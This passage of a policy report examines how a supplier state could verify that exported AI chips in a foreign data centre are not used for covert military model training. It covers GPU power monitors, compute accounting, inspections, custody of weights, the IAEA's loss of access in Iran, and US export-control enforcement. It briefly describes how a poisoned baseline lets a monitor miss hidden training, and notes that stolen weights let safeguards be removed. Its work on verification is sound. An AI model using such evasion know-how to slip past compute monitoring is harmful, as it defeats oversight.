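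Disguising training also makes it less efficient. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments, mixing training with other work or slowing it down reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Hiding from the simulated facility meter required irregular training steps, and in small tests a model trained this way needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality. A state with plenty of spare chips might accept these losses for a small model, but probably not for a frontier one.

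These methods would help little during the hypothetical run, because the declared work is itself training. A detector would correctly report 90 days of training but wouldn't show whether there was one run or two. The methods are more useful when an operator says its chips are not training, for example after the run, or when a retailer claims the exemption for recommender systems.

A more general check could look for any departure from the declared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one H200 GPU drew during permitted work, then used a program to flag anything different. Without any examples of hidden training, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among answers to users, typically within three seconds.

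The weak point is the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles the permitted work.

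False alarms could also be a problem at scale. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 50,000 chips each had a monitor with this error rate, inspectors would get about 5,700 false alarms an hour. The error rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but a real system would need to combine signals from many chips before alerting inspectors. Even a correct alarm would mean only that the work was undeclared, and that work might be a repair test or a scientific calculation.

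Kimpson tested the method on one small model and declared only idle time and the two stages of answering a request. Nobody has shown that the method can distinguish a declared frontier run from a second training run happening at the same time.

### A neutral place to examine the data

Reruns require the tenant's code, data and weights, which it may not want to show to anyone. Both Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a separate verification facility that both sides trust. For the hypothetical run, it might work like this:

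1. The verifier picks a set of hashes from the recorder and the transcript.
2. The operator brings the matching data and snapshots to the facility in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, and rerun the chosen segments.
4. They run any other tests that the two sides have agreed on, such as a search for listed kinds of data.
5. Only the results leave, ideally as a pass or a fail, and the facility erases everything else.

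Scher and Thiergart expect that rerunning the recorded computation can be used to verify practically all properties of a training run, including the model's design, settings and data. The operator would have to hand over the whole transcript, which would put the tenant's most valuable secrets in one place. A host state would probably want its own guards at the door, a say in choosing the software, and control over what data leaves over the cables.

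The facility's chips, too, could have been secretly altered. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a 2026 review that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites, concludes that no single technique can rule out hidden changes to a chip by a highly capable adversary. The fingerprinting proposal would therefore put recorders around the facility as well and limit what can get out. If the only output is a pass or a fail, an altered chip has little opportunity to leak the weights. It could still falsify the result, so the two sides might repeat some tests on chips from different suppliers.

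Estimates of how long this would take are rough. In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart estimated that methods for proving a transcript is genuine were one to three years away, and rated their feasibility as medium. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of the recorder in a few months. A system that can resist a hostile government would take longer, because security specialists would have to test it by attacking it, and it would need a secure building and an agreement on who runs it.

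### Deciding whether the declared run is civilian

If all of this worked, the verifier would know that the tenant trained the declared model on the declared data, and that the cluster had no spare capacity for another significant run. The supplier state could then enforce some of the narrower promises in a licence, such as a ban on listed kinds of training data.

Writing a test for "civilian" itself would be harder. Baker and colleagues say their scheme could help verify military limits, but they mean rules about models, data and code. They leave others to work out whether a technical rule achieves its political purpose. For instance, a limit on how well a model may write missile guidance software might exclude a strong coding model made for banks but would allow a model that sorts an army's correspondence.

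An official would still have to judge the model's purpose from contracts, payments and intelligence, but could be sure which model had been trained. If a company claimed to have trained a small translation model and the transcript showed a trillion-parameter system, the supplier state would have good reason to ask who had paid for the extra computing.

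## Keeping the check going for months and after the run ends

Suppose inspectors spend the first week of the hypothetical run in the data centre, see everything they ask for, and find nothing wrong. Their findings will go out of date at different speeds. Removing 500 chips takes technicians, lorries and probably several days, so a chip count from the first week is still useful in the third. But a new tenant can log in within an hour, an engineer can load different software on a server in minutes, and the existing tenant can decide that the model is for someone else without touching a machine.

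Inspectors would have to visit often to catch an undeclared job that runs only briefly each day. Suppose the operator runs one for 72 minutes a day, or 5% of the time, and inspectors can recognise it only if it is running when they walk in. Three visits at random times over 90 days would have a 14% chance (1 − 0.95^3) of catching it. A 95% chance would require 59 visits, or about two every three days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers inspections deployable today, but calls them labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

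### What fits into an unexplained 5%

Compute accounting can cover the time between visits, but it leaves an unexplained remainder. If this were 5% of the declared work when the hypothetical run ends, that would be a good result, since even the tightest power-metering scheme described earlier could leave about three times as much.

0.05 × 1.6 × 10^26 ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

This equals four and a half days of the whole cluster, or about fifty times the training of the Llama 2 model behind ChatBIT.

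Adapting a finished model takes far less. Suppose someone takes a model with 10^11 active parameters and trains it further on 10^9 tokens, roughly the text of several thousand books. By the rule of six:

6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

At 40% utilisation the cluster does 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the adaptation would take 30 seconds. ChatBIT's adaptation probably needed less. If each of its 100,000 military records had 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the cluster could have done it in under half a second.

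| Undeclared job | FLOP | Time on the whole cluster | Share of the declared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second run of the same size | 1.6 × 10^26 | 90 days | 100% |
| The unexplained remainder | 8 × 10^24 | 4.5 days | 5% |
| Training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 | 1.6 × 10^23 | About 2 hours | 0.1% |
| Adapting the larger model | 6 × 10^20 | 30 seconds | 0.0004% |

With a 5% margin, accounting could rule out a second frontier run, but the verifier could not detect misuse below about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. About 13,000 adaptations of the kind in the last row would fit below that limit. To detect one, the verifier would have to account for the cluster's work to within four parts in a million. Hardware faults would stop the run nearly every hour, and a single five-minute stop leaves enough time for ten such adaptations.

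Doing the accounts every day would narrow the margin only if the errors were random. Ninety independent daily errors would partly cancel, reducing the error in the total to 5% ÷ √90, or about 0.5%, which would still leave room for more than a thousand adaptations. But much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast the cluster could have worked, and that error would be the same every day, so it would not cancel.

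Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small uses could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error, and they don't expect interviews or whistleblowers to reveal them. They also say small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, so an army's most useful job could be one of the hardest to find. A record of every job would be more likely to reveal it, because this method doesn't depend on subtracting one large estimate from another.

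### How often to look

Nuclear inspectors also have to choose how often to check. Under the guidelines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that verifies the peaceful use of nuclear material, inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Such intervals depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, because inspectors have to notice a loss while there is still time to respond.

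By the same reasoning, a monthly check of the hypothetical cluster would be frequent enough to find a second frontier run, which needs the whole cluster for 90 days, but far too infrequent for a two-hour job. The table compares four checking schedules.

| Rhythm | Burden | Exposure of trade secrets | Longest unobserved interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | A team on site for days or weeks | Limited to what inspectors see on the visit | About a year, or nearly two if the date varies |
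| Monthly report | Office work for the operator | Low, because the operator writes the report | No limit, unless somebody checks the reports |
| Resident inspectors | About five people for each post staffed day and night, plus escorts | High, because they see staff, equipment and routines every day | Minutes or hours for equipment, but software can run unseen |
| Continuous recording | Recorders on every line, storage and a guarded building | Low for hashes, higher when a verifier asks for the data | Almost none on recorded lines, no limit on any others |

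An annual audit could miss the hypothetical 90-day run completely. If inspectors come on one random day of the year, they have about a 25% chance of arriving during the run. Monthly reports, which US rules already require on some shipments, would at least cover the right period, but they contain only what the operator chooses to write. They are most useful as dated statements that inspectors can later compare with other evidence.

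*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras. In the regime Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient, inspectors initially have ongoing physical access, while cameras, power meters, network sensors and the chips themselves provide further evidence. Better automatic checks could later reduce the inspectors' work. The paper assesses only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that would probably decide whether a host state accepts resident inspectors.

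They also describe switching off any chips whose work nobody can verify, then continuing to check that the chips stay off. This could be useful between training runs, when a power meter could easily show that a cluster's draw had fallen from its normal 35 megawatts to almost nothing.

Inspections may be affordable. In his study of nuclear arms control, Baker estimates that inspecting the chips used for large-scale AI development would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it covers the direct costs of inspections but not the price of new hardware. The host would also worry about what the inspectors learn. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected state accompany inspectors continuously, which protects secrets but also lets the host know where the inspectors are at all times.

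Unlike the other schedules, continuous recording lets a verifier that becomes suspicious in the tenth week check the third, provided recorders have collected hashes since the first day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a scheme in which the verifier can challenge the records as often or as rarely as it likes, while the operator must keep the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires. A licence would therefore have to set a storage period longer than the run, or the operator could delete the evidence before anyone asked for it.

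But the recorder is still only a design, and it would need people on site to watch for other ways out of the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level framework for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice inspections, hardware tests and continuous monitoring for active deception. The researchers who proposed the framework call its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

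For a 90-day run starting tomorrow, resident inspectors with cameras would therefore be the strongest of the four options. They could keep the chip count up to date and might notice a change of tenant, but they would miss a 30-second job.

### Seals, cameras and the gap in Iran

Seals and cameras can preserve some of what inspectors know while they are away. The IAEA uses cameras designed to reveal tampering, and its inspectors read device logs on site under the facility owner's supervision. Reading them on site avoids a permanent data link, which the host might suspect is used for spying. It also delays discovery. If an inspector reads the recordings once a month, something removed on day 2 may go unnoticed until day 30.

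Nuclear inspectors call an unbroken record of this kind "continuity of knowledge". They lose it when monitoring stops for so long that they can no longer verify where the material is, what condition it is in, or whether anyone has moved it (Financial Express, *Where is Iran's enriched uranium*).

This happened in Iran. Until June 2025 the IAEA inspected sites there almost daily, and it calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation. Iran later let inspectors into undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*. But by November 2025 the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites,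 where it had no access.

Satellite images could not make up for the lack of access. In February 2026, the day before a new war began, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It also saw activity at two enrichment sites, but said it could not confirm what the activity was for without access.

The gap has now lasted well over a year. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not verify the location or state of the 440.9 kg and did not know where about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium was, according to Bloomberg in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear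 material from peaceful activity*. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing began. They visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but that visit can't account for uranium stored elsewhere.

The IAEA concluded that it could not rule out diversion, but it did not find that any had taken place. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had not moved. Iran says it can't restore normal inspections under the threat of attack, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. A host state might make the same argument about a data centre if it expected foreign inspectors' reports to help an enemy choose targets.

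### Where the nuclear comparison fails

If inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment. Finding all 440.9 kg would settle much of the doubt, however long they had been away. A supplier state that lost track of chips for a time could likewise recover by counting them again.

After a gap in monitoring, the verifier couldn't recover its knowledge of what the chips had done. In one unmonitored week, the hypothetical cluster could do 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the chips would look the same afterwards. The operator's records might show what the chips did that week, but past computing leaves no stock of material for the verifier to measure.

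Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Stealing nuclear material also depletes the stock, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. A general-purpose model also has no measurement comparable to enrichment, which gives inspectors a clue about purpose because a state has much less civilian use for uranium enriched to 60% than to the few per cent that power plants need.

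Nuclear verification also shows the risk of checking only declared sites. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest systems that states have widely adopted, but an earlier IAEA system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. A check on the 50,000 declared chips could have the same weakness, since someone could adapt the finished model on undeclared chips.

### When the weights leave the building

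Someone could send out a 2-terabyte copy of the trillion-parameter model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in under half an hour. They could adapt the smaller model, which has 10^11 parameters, in about 13 hours using only four servers with eight H100-class chips each. The chips would draw about 22 kilowatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

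Even if verifiers proved that every operation in the 90-day run was part of a civilian project, an army could use the resulting model the following week. The model's built-in safeguards might not prevent this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever obtains the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. Tricking a model with a prompt does not give the user an unrestricted copy.

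Strict custody would keep the weights in places where someone can watch them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives an idea of what this involves:

- The weights stay in isolated networks called weight enclaves, each inside a single building.
- Enclaves in different buildings have no direct network connection.
- Only authorised software runs inside an enclave.
- A limit applies to the rate at which data can leave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

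If outgoing data were limited to about 500 kilobits per second, copying out a complete 2-terabyte model would take a year. This limit might be acceptable during training, when little data needs to leave the cluster. A cluster answering customers' questions at full capacity would send out thousands of times as much text, so verifiers would also have to check that the answers contained nothing else.

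The standard is meant to protect weights from theft, and it works best if the company that holds them wants to keep them secret. In the hypothetical case, the tenant or the host state might pass on a copy, so someone else would need to control the keys. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and nobody can deploy or transfer the model without a third party's approval. But locking wouldn't stop a tenant from using the model for military work inside the approved data centre.

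Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEGs could form a "logical wall" around approved devices that prevents the weights from being moved elsewhere to be run or adapted. A developer could still train a forbidden model for its own use. Aarne and Petrie think companies will become less willing to do this as training costs rise, because they couldn't deploy such a model publicly. This is plausible for a company that needs paying customers, but a defence ministry might pay for a model that the public never sees.

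### Use only through a supervised service

Custody also lets verifiers supervise how people use the model. The weights would stay in a monitored data centre, and customers would send requests and receive answers. Scher and Thiergart call this a promising way to monitor a deployed model, but a difficult one, because verifiers would have to know about every copy in use.

A supervised service would add evidence of who uses the model after training and for what purpose. The operator could check each customer, record its requests and close its account if it broke the rules. Meta could not do this with ChatBIT's developers. If customers could adapt the model only within the service, the operator would also have a record of the data they used, so a verifier might find a collection of military dialogues even though adapting the model took less than a second.

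Supervision has its own drawbacks. A bank may not want anyone to read its requests, so the service might have to search them automatically and show inspectors only suspicious ones. An arms company could still send requests through an intermediary, and they might look like an airline's. The developer also could not publish the weights or sell copies to customers that want to run the model themselves.

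The supervision would have to continue as long as the model was worth misusing, which could be years after a 90-day run. Baker and colleagues doubt that any scheme can permanently stop a particular capability from spreading, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They suggest using verification to oversee the newest capabilities while defences catch up. A licence could therefore end the custody requirement once anyone can download a model of similar ability.

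## When the host refuses access or the promise is broken

An export licence puts duties on companies, but foreign inspectors can enter a country only if its government lets them. The host issues their visas, polices the site, and decides what its secrecy laws allow an operator to disclose. Its security services can also tell the operator's staff what not to say. US law claims some authority over companies abroad. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, a foreign recipient of goods under US export rules must produce its transaction records when a BIS official asks. But if the host forbids this, the operator has to break one country's law or the other's, and its staff and buildings are in the host's territory.

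A host can keep inspectors from learning what they need in at least four ways.

| Form | What happens in the hypothetical case | Why it is hard to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | A ministry tells the US embassy that no visit will take place | The host may give a respectable reason, such as national security |
| Delay | The ministry doesn't reply, or offers a date after the run has ended | The host can say that it never refused |
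| Restricted visit | Inspectors may count the chips but not read the logs or meet the tenant | The host can say that it cooperated |
| Legal ban on disclosure | The operator admits inspectors, but a privacy law stops it from naming its tenants | The operator may be honest and have no choice |

An outright refusal is probably the worst option for a host with something to hide, because it gives the supplier state a clear decision to respond to. A ministry that took three months to find a convenient date would keep inspectors out until the 90-day run was over, without ever refusing access.

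Restricted visits are harder to classify because someone has to decide how much access is enough. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) says that officials can rate a check as favourable, unfavourable or unverified, and that restricted access to a facility can lead to an unverified rating.

### Blocked checks in China

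The 1998 terms let China decide whether and when a check took place, and the later terms seem to have been similar. GAO reported in 2008 that in 2004 the American and Chinese governments had reached a classified understanding on visits. Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach to Preventing PRC Access* summarises a congressional report from December 2023, which criticised the fact that checks in China still needed Chinese approval and had to take place within 180 days of shipment. American officers had up to five years in other countries.

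Kevin Kurland, a BIS official, said that before October 2022 the Chinese government "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). China had closed its borders to most visitors during those years because of the pandemic, so it is unclear how much of the gap was deliberate obstruction.

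### The policy of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS changed its regulations and issued a memorandum on foreign governments that prevent checks. Together, these documents linked two existing lists:

- The Unverified List names foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS couldn't confirm. BIS may have been unable to find the company, the company may have been unable to produce the goods, or the host government may have blocked the check. Exporters can't use licence exceptions for a listed company. If a shipment needs no licence, they must first get a signed statement in which the company agrees to future checks.
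- The Entity List names companies that BIS has reasonable cause to believe are acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or may do so. Exporters need a licence for whatever items the company's entry specifies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation grounds for adding a company to the Entity List. It states that a company may pose a significant risk because of circumstances outside its control. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's top enforcement official, said BIS would use the Entity List if "the delay is extreme enough" (Export Compliance Daily, 2022).

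This may be unfair to an honest company, but it gives the company a reason to press its government to admit the inspectors. A month later, Che reported in the South China Morning Post that affected Chinese organisations were contacting US officials to arrange checks.

The number of checks then rose sharply. Kurland said BIS completed over 130 in China in the year after the announcement. According to the inspector general, whose figures include Hong Kong, BIS selected 62 exports for checks after delivery in fiscal year 2022, 238 in fiscal year 2023 (which began six days before the policy), and 174 in fiscal year 2024. These figures aren't directly comparable with Kurland's, because some of the selected checks never took place. Kurland also said BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

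It is less certain that the policy caused the increase. Axelrod himself dated the improvement from the end of China's lockdowns, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). The end of the lockdowns can't be the whole explanation, since Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, was already reporting "better behavior" in early December 2022, when China was only beginning to lift its restrictions. But BIS had also made some progress before the policy, which is hard to reconcile with Kurland's account. It removed nine Chinese companies from the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy, because it had been able to verify them.

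The threat of listing probably helped, but the improvement may not last. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022), Estevez warned that China's attitude had changed like this before.

BIS also seems to have applied the policy loosely. Two members of Congress complained that 27 companies removed from the Unverified List in August 2023 had spent an average of 728 days on it without further action, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). The policy was in effect for about the last ten months of that time. BIS hadn't said which companies were listed because of their government, so outsiders can't tell how many deadlines it missed.

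### Two periods of 60 days against a 90-day run

Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* confirms the waiting periods in the memorandum. If BIS can't carry out a check within 60 days of requesting it, it starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the host still blocks the check 60 days after that listing, BIS starts the process for the Entity List, in which a committee of officials from several departments decides by majority vote. The Entity List process therefore starts at least 120 days after BIS requests the check.

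Suppose BIS requests a check on the day the hypothetical run starts, and the host doesn't reply.

| Time since the request | What BIS does | State of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | Requests a check | Starting |
| 60 days | Begins the process for the Unverified List | Two thirds complete, with about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP done |
| 90 days | Waits | Finished, and the tenant has the weights |
| 120 days or more | Begins the process for the Entity List | Finished at least a month ago |

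BIS could request a check earlier, when the chips arrived. If the operator needed four months to install them, the Entity List process could then begin at about the same time as the run. But inspectors who came promptly would find the chips still in boxes. They could confirm the delivery but not how anyone was using the chips, so BIS would have to request another check during the run.

The timetable also works only if BIS notices when a deadline passes. Otherwise, a host could gain months of delay without doing anything. The inspector general examined 642 checks that BIS had selected for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and found 99 still open. Officials had never carried out 23 of them. Of the other 76, half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, the results had been unsatisfactory but BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its internal watch list. Managers learned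 of the backlog only from the audit. BIS has since agreed to monitor checks more closely.

### When each response takes effect

BIS has a faster option than the two lists. Akin Gump describes an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell a particular exporter that it needs a licence for certain activities. BIS can give this notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. The notice could stop the next shipment almost at once, but none of the available responses would reliably stop the training run.

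| Response | How soon it could take effect | What it would do to the 50,000 installed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping further shipments | Days | Nothing |
| Revoking the licence | Days or weeks | Nothing, unless the operator chose to obey |
| Unverified List | More than 60 days | Very little |
| Entity List | More than 120 days | Make repairs and software updates harder to get |
| Penalties | Often years | Nothing directly |
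| Withdrawing software and support | Days or weeks | Make faults slower to fix |
| Remote disabling | Minutes, if the chips allowed it | Stop them |

Being placed on the Unverified List would have little effect on this operator, because exporting advanced chips to many countries already requires a licence. Being placed on the Entity List would be more serious. BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies in the second to fourth quarters of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The Entity List's restrictions can also cover software. In July 2025, BIS fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for supplying chip-design software and hardware to listed parties in China.

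A listed operator might try to buy through a subsidiary if the Affiliates Rule were still suspended. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it.

Penalties can be large but can take years to arrive. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to a Chinese company under US export restrictions between March 2021 and June 2022. A fine of this size may deter an exporter, but the exporter doesn't train the model, and an operator with no business in the United States might never pay a fine.

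Withdrawing support would also take effect slowly, because the operator would keep the software it had already installed and could probably finish a 90-day run with it.

Remote disabling would be fast enough, but Nvidia says its fleet software can't do it, and the Chip Security Act would not require it. A host could also disconnect the cluster from the internet to block the command. Chips that stopped working without a new signed permit every 30 days would avoid this problem. If the host refused a check on day 10 and the supplier state withheld the next permit, the training run would stop by day 30. But the shutdown would also cut off any hospital or bank using the same chips, and a host that feared this might buy its chips elsewhere.

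Most of these measures fall on companies. Under the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department could also use import restrictions and Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Import restrictions could hurt a host state much more than losing one data centre's suppliers, but they would also hurt American importers and companies that had nothing to do with the chips.

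### Leverage before and after delivery

Before delivery, the supplier state can withhold all 50,000 chips. Once the chips are running, the supplier can withhold only later deliveries and support. It has even less leverage after the training run, because removing every chip would still leave the tenant with the model weights. The host therefore loses much less by refusing access in the last week of the run than by refusing before the first shipment.

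The United States has offered benefits without first settling the terms of access for inspectors. In 2007, the Commerce Department began letting selected Chinese companies receive controlled goods without individual licences if they accepted on-site reviews. More than a year later, GAO found that the department had no agreement with China designed for those reviews, and recommended suspending the programme until it had one. The department replied that its classified 2004 understanding with China was sufficient. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment had received any under the programme, so the department still had some leverage.

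Phased deliveries would preserve more of it. The 50,000 chips could arrive in five batches of 10,000, each delivered only after a completed check of the previous one. If the host refused a check after the first batch, the tenant would need 450 days to finish the declared run. But in 90 days it could still perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 200 times the compute used to train the Llama 2 model behind ChatBIT, so phasing would protect mainly against a frontier run.

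The supplier state could also require one of its own companies to run the data centre. An American operator would be subject to US law even abroad, and could stop a job or preserve its logs without waiting for a visit. The host could still threaten the operator's local staff or seize the building, but this would be a much more visible breach than ignoring a letter from an embassy.

Withholding spare parts would take years to put much pressure on the host. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the operator couldn't replace them, it would lose only about 1.2% of them, or 600 chips, in 90 days. Withholding upgrades would probably be more effective, because a host that plans to build more data centres would risk not getting the next generation of chips, unless another country sells something comparable.

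### How much proof a response needs

Responding also requires judging what happened. Missing chip-hours and unexpected jobs are reasons to ask questions, but neither proves military use.

US rules require different amounts of proof for different responses. BIS can put a company on the Unverified List after an incomplete check, without evidence of a violation. Diaz Trade Law points out that a receptionist's failure to pass on an embassy's letter could have the same result as a diversion. The Entity List requires "specific and articulable facts", but those facts can be about the host's obstruction. Neither listing therefore shows that anyone trained a military model. A criminal conviction requires proof of a violation, which may be hardest to get when the host controls the witnesses and records.

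The best evidence may also be secret. If the supplier state learned of a military customer from an intercepted message, publishing the message could reveal how the state got it. The state could instead brief allies privately or use the message to decide which records to request. But if it acted without showing any evidence, the host could call the accusation a pretext, and other buyers might worry about being treated the same way.

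### Whether the supplier state would act

Recent American enforcement has been harsher but less predictable. Mondaq reports that penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. But the administration suddenly rolled back some stricter controls after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, objects that the department has authorised sales of a chip model that parts of China's defence industry had requested. A host might reasonably conclude that it could avoid a penalty by negotiating.

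The supplier state may be even less willing to punish an ally. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a useful example, although the public dispute is about trust in the country, not a refused inspection. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into the same export group as close allies. Its main AI company, G42, could then buy advanced chips without a licence until April 2027. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the country's national security adviser. If G42 kept inspectors out, it would be hard to separate the company's decision from the state's.

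The security case rests partly on the war with Iran. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. An American official said this showed the UAE was a reliable ally. The Commerce Department also cited the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of technology. EnterpriseAM reports that BIS keeps an export control officer in the country, who works with Emirati authorities against illicit buyers.

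Critics reply that military help doesn't show that a country can protect a data centre. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made this point while acknowledging that the UAE had been a great partner against Iran. Others object to putting so much computing power outside the United States.

Critics also suspect a conflict of interest. In January 2025, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for a 49% stake in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. A Democratic member of Congress said the chip decision looked as if it could be an illegal "pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said he had not discussed the chips with the Trump family or the company's executives.

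The airstrikes are good evidence that the UAE shares American aims against Iran, but they are little evidence of who uses its chips. The officer in the country is more relevant, because that person can follow up on a suspicious shipment without first arranging a trip. Nobody has shown that the decision was made in return for the investment. Even so, an operator that thinks its political connections will protect it has less reason to fear a penalty.

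The expiry date gives the United States some leverage that doesn't depend on accusing an ally. If G42 hasn't become an American company by 6 April 2027, it will have to apply to BIS to keep its access, and the United States could then ask for inspections as a condition of approval. EnterpriseAM contrasts this with Saudi Arabia's access, which depends on a licence that the United States can revoke for a specific product or user. Neither arrangement would by itself stop chips already running.

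### Making refusal costly in advance

Some would say that refusal is less useful to a host than this suggests. The supplier state learns something from a refusal, and the two governments can agree on the penalty beforehand.

A refusal to admit inspectors is stronger evidence of a military run when fewer honest hosts would also refuse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a run is military. If 90% of hosts with a military run would refuse inspectors, but so would 45% of honest hosts, a refusal raises the probability only to about 18%. An honest host has less reason to refuse once the governments have agreed on who may visit, what they may see, and how they will protect trade secrets. If only 5% of honest hosts would refuse under such an agreement, and 90% of hosts with a military run still would, a refusal raises the probability to about 67%.

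A dishonest host would adapt. If refusal led to a certain penalty, it might admit the inspectors and hide the evidence, or offer a tour of the building without access to the logs. An agreement would therefore have to define a completed check by what inspectors must see. It would also need:

- a deadline of days, since two periods of 60 days are longer than the run;
- a penalty that starts automatically unless both governments agree to stop it, so that nobody has to decide whether to punish an ally;
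- deliveries or permits that the supplier state can still withhold;
- a short list of acceptable reasons for delay, such as an attack on the site, with a new date for the visit;
- a duty to preserve the logs and snapshots while any dispute lasts.

The host could still break the agreement, and the supplier state would still not know what the chips had computed. But the supplier state could act on the host's refusal of access alone, without proving military use or revealing its intelligence.

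The exporting government would also have to keep its own side of the bargain, because withholding the next shipment is a weak threat if the host already expects it to be a year late. Current and former BIS employees told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that Kessler was personally screening every licence application, which had created a huge bottleneck. American companies selling to China said that some of their applications had waited for more than a year.
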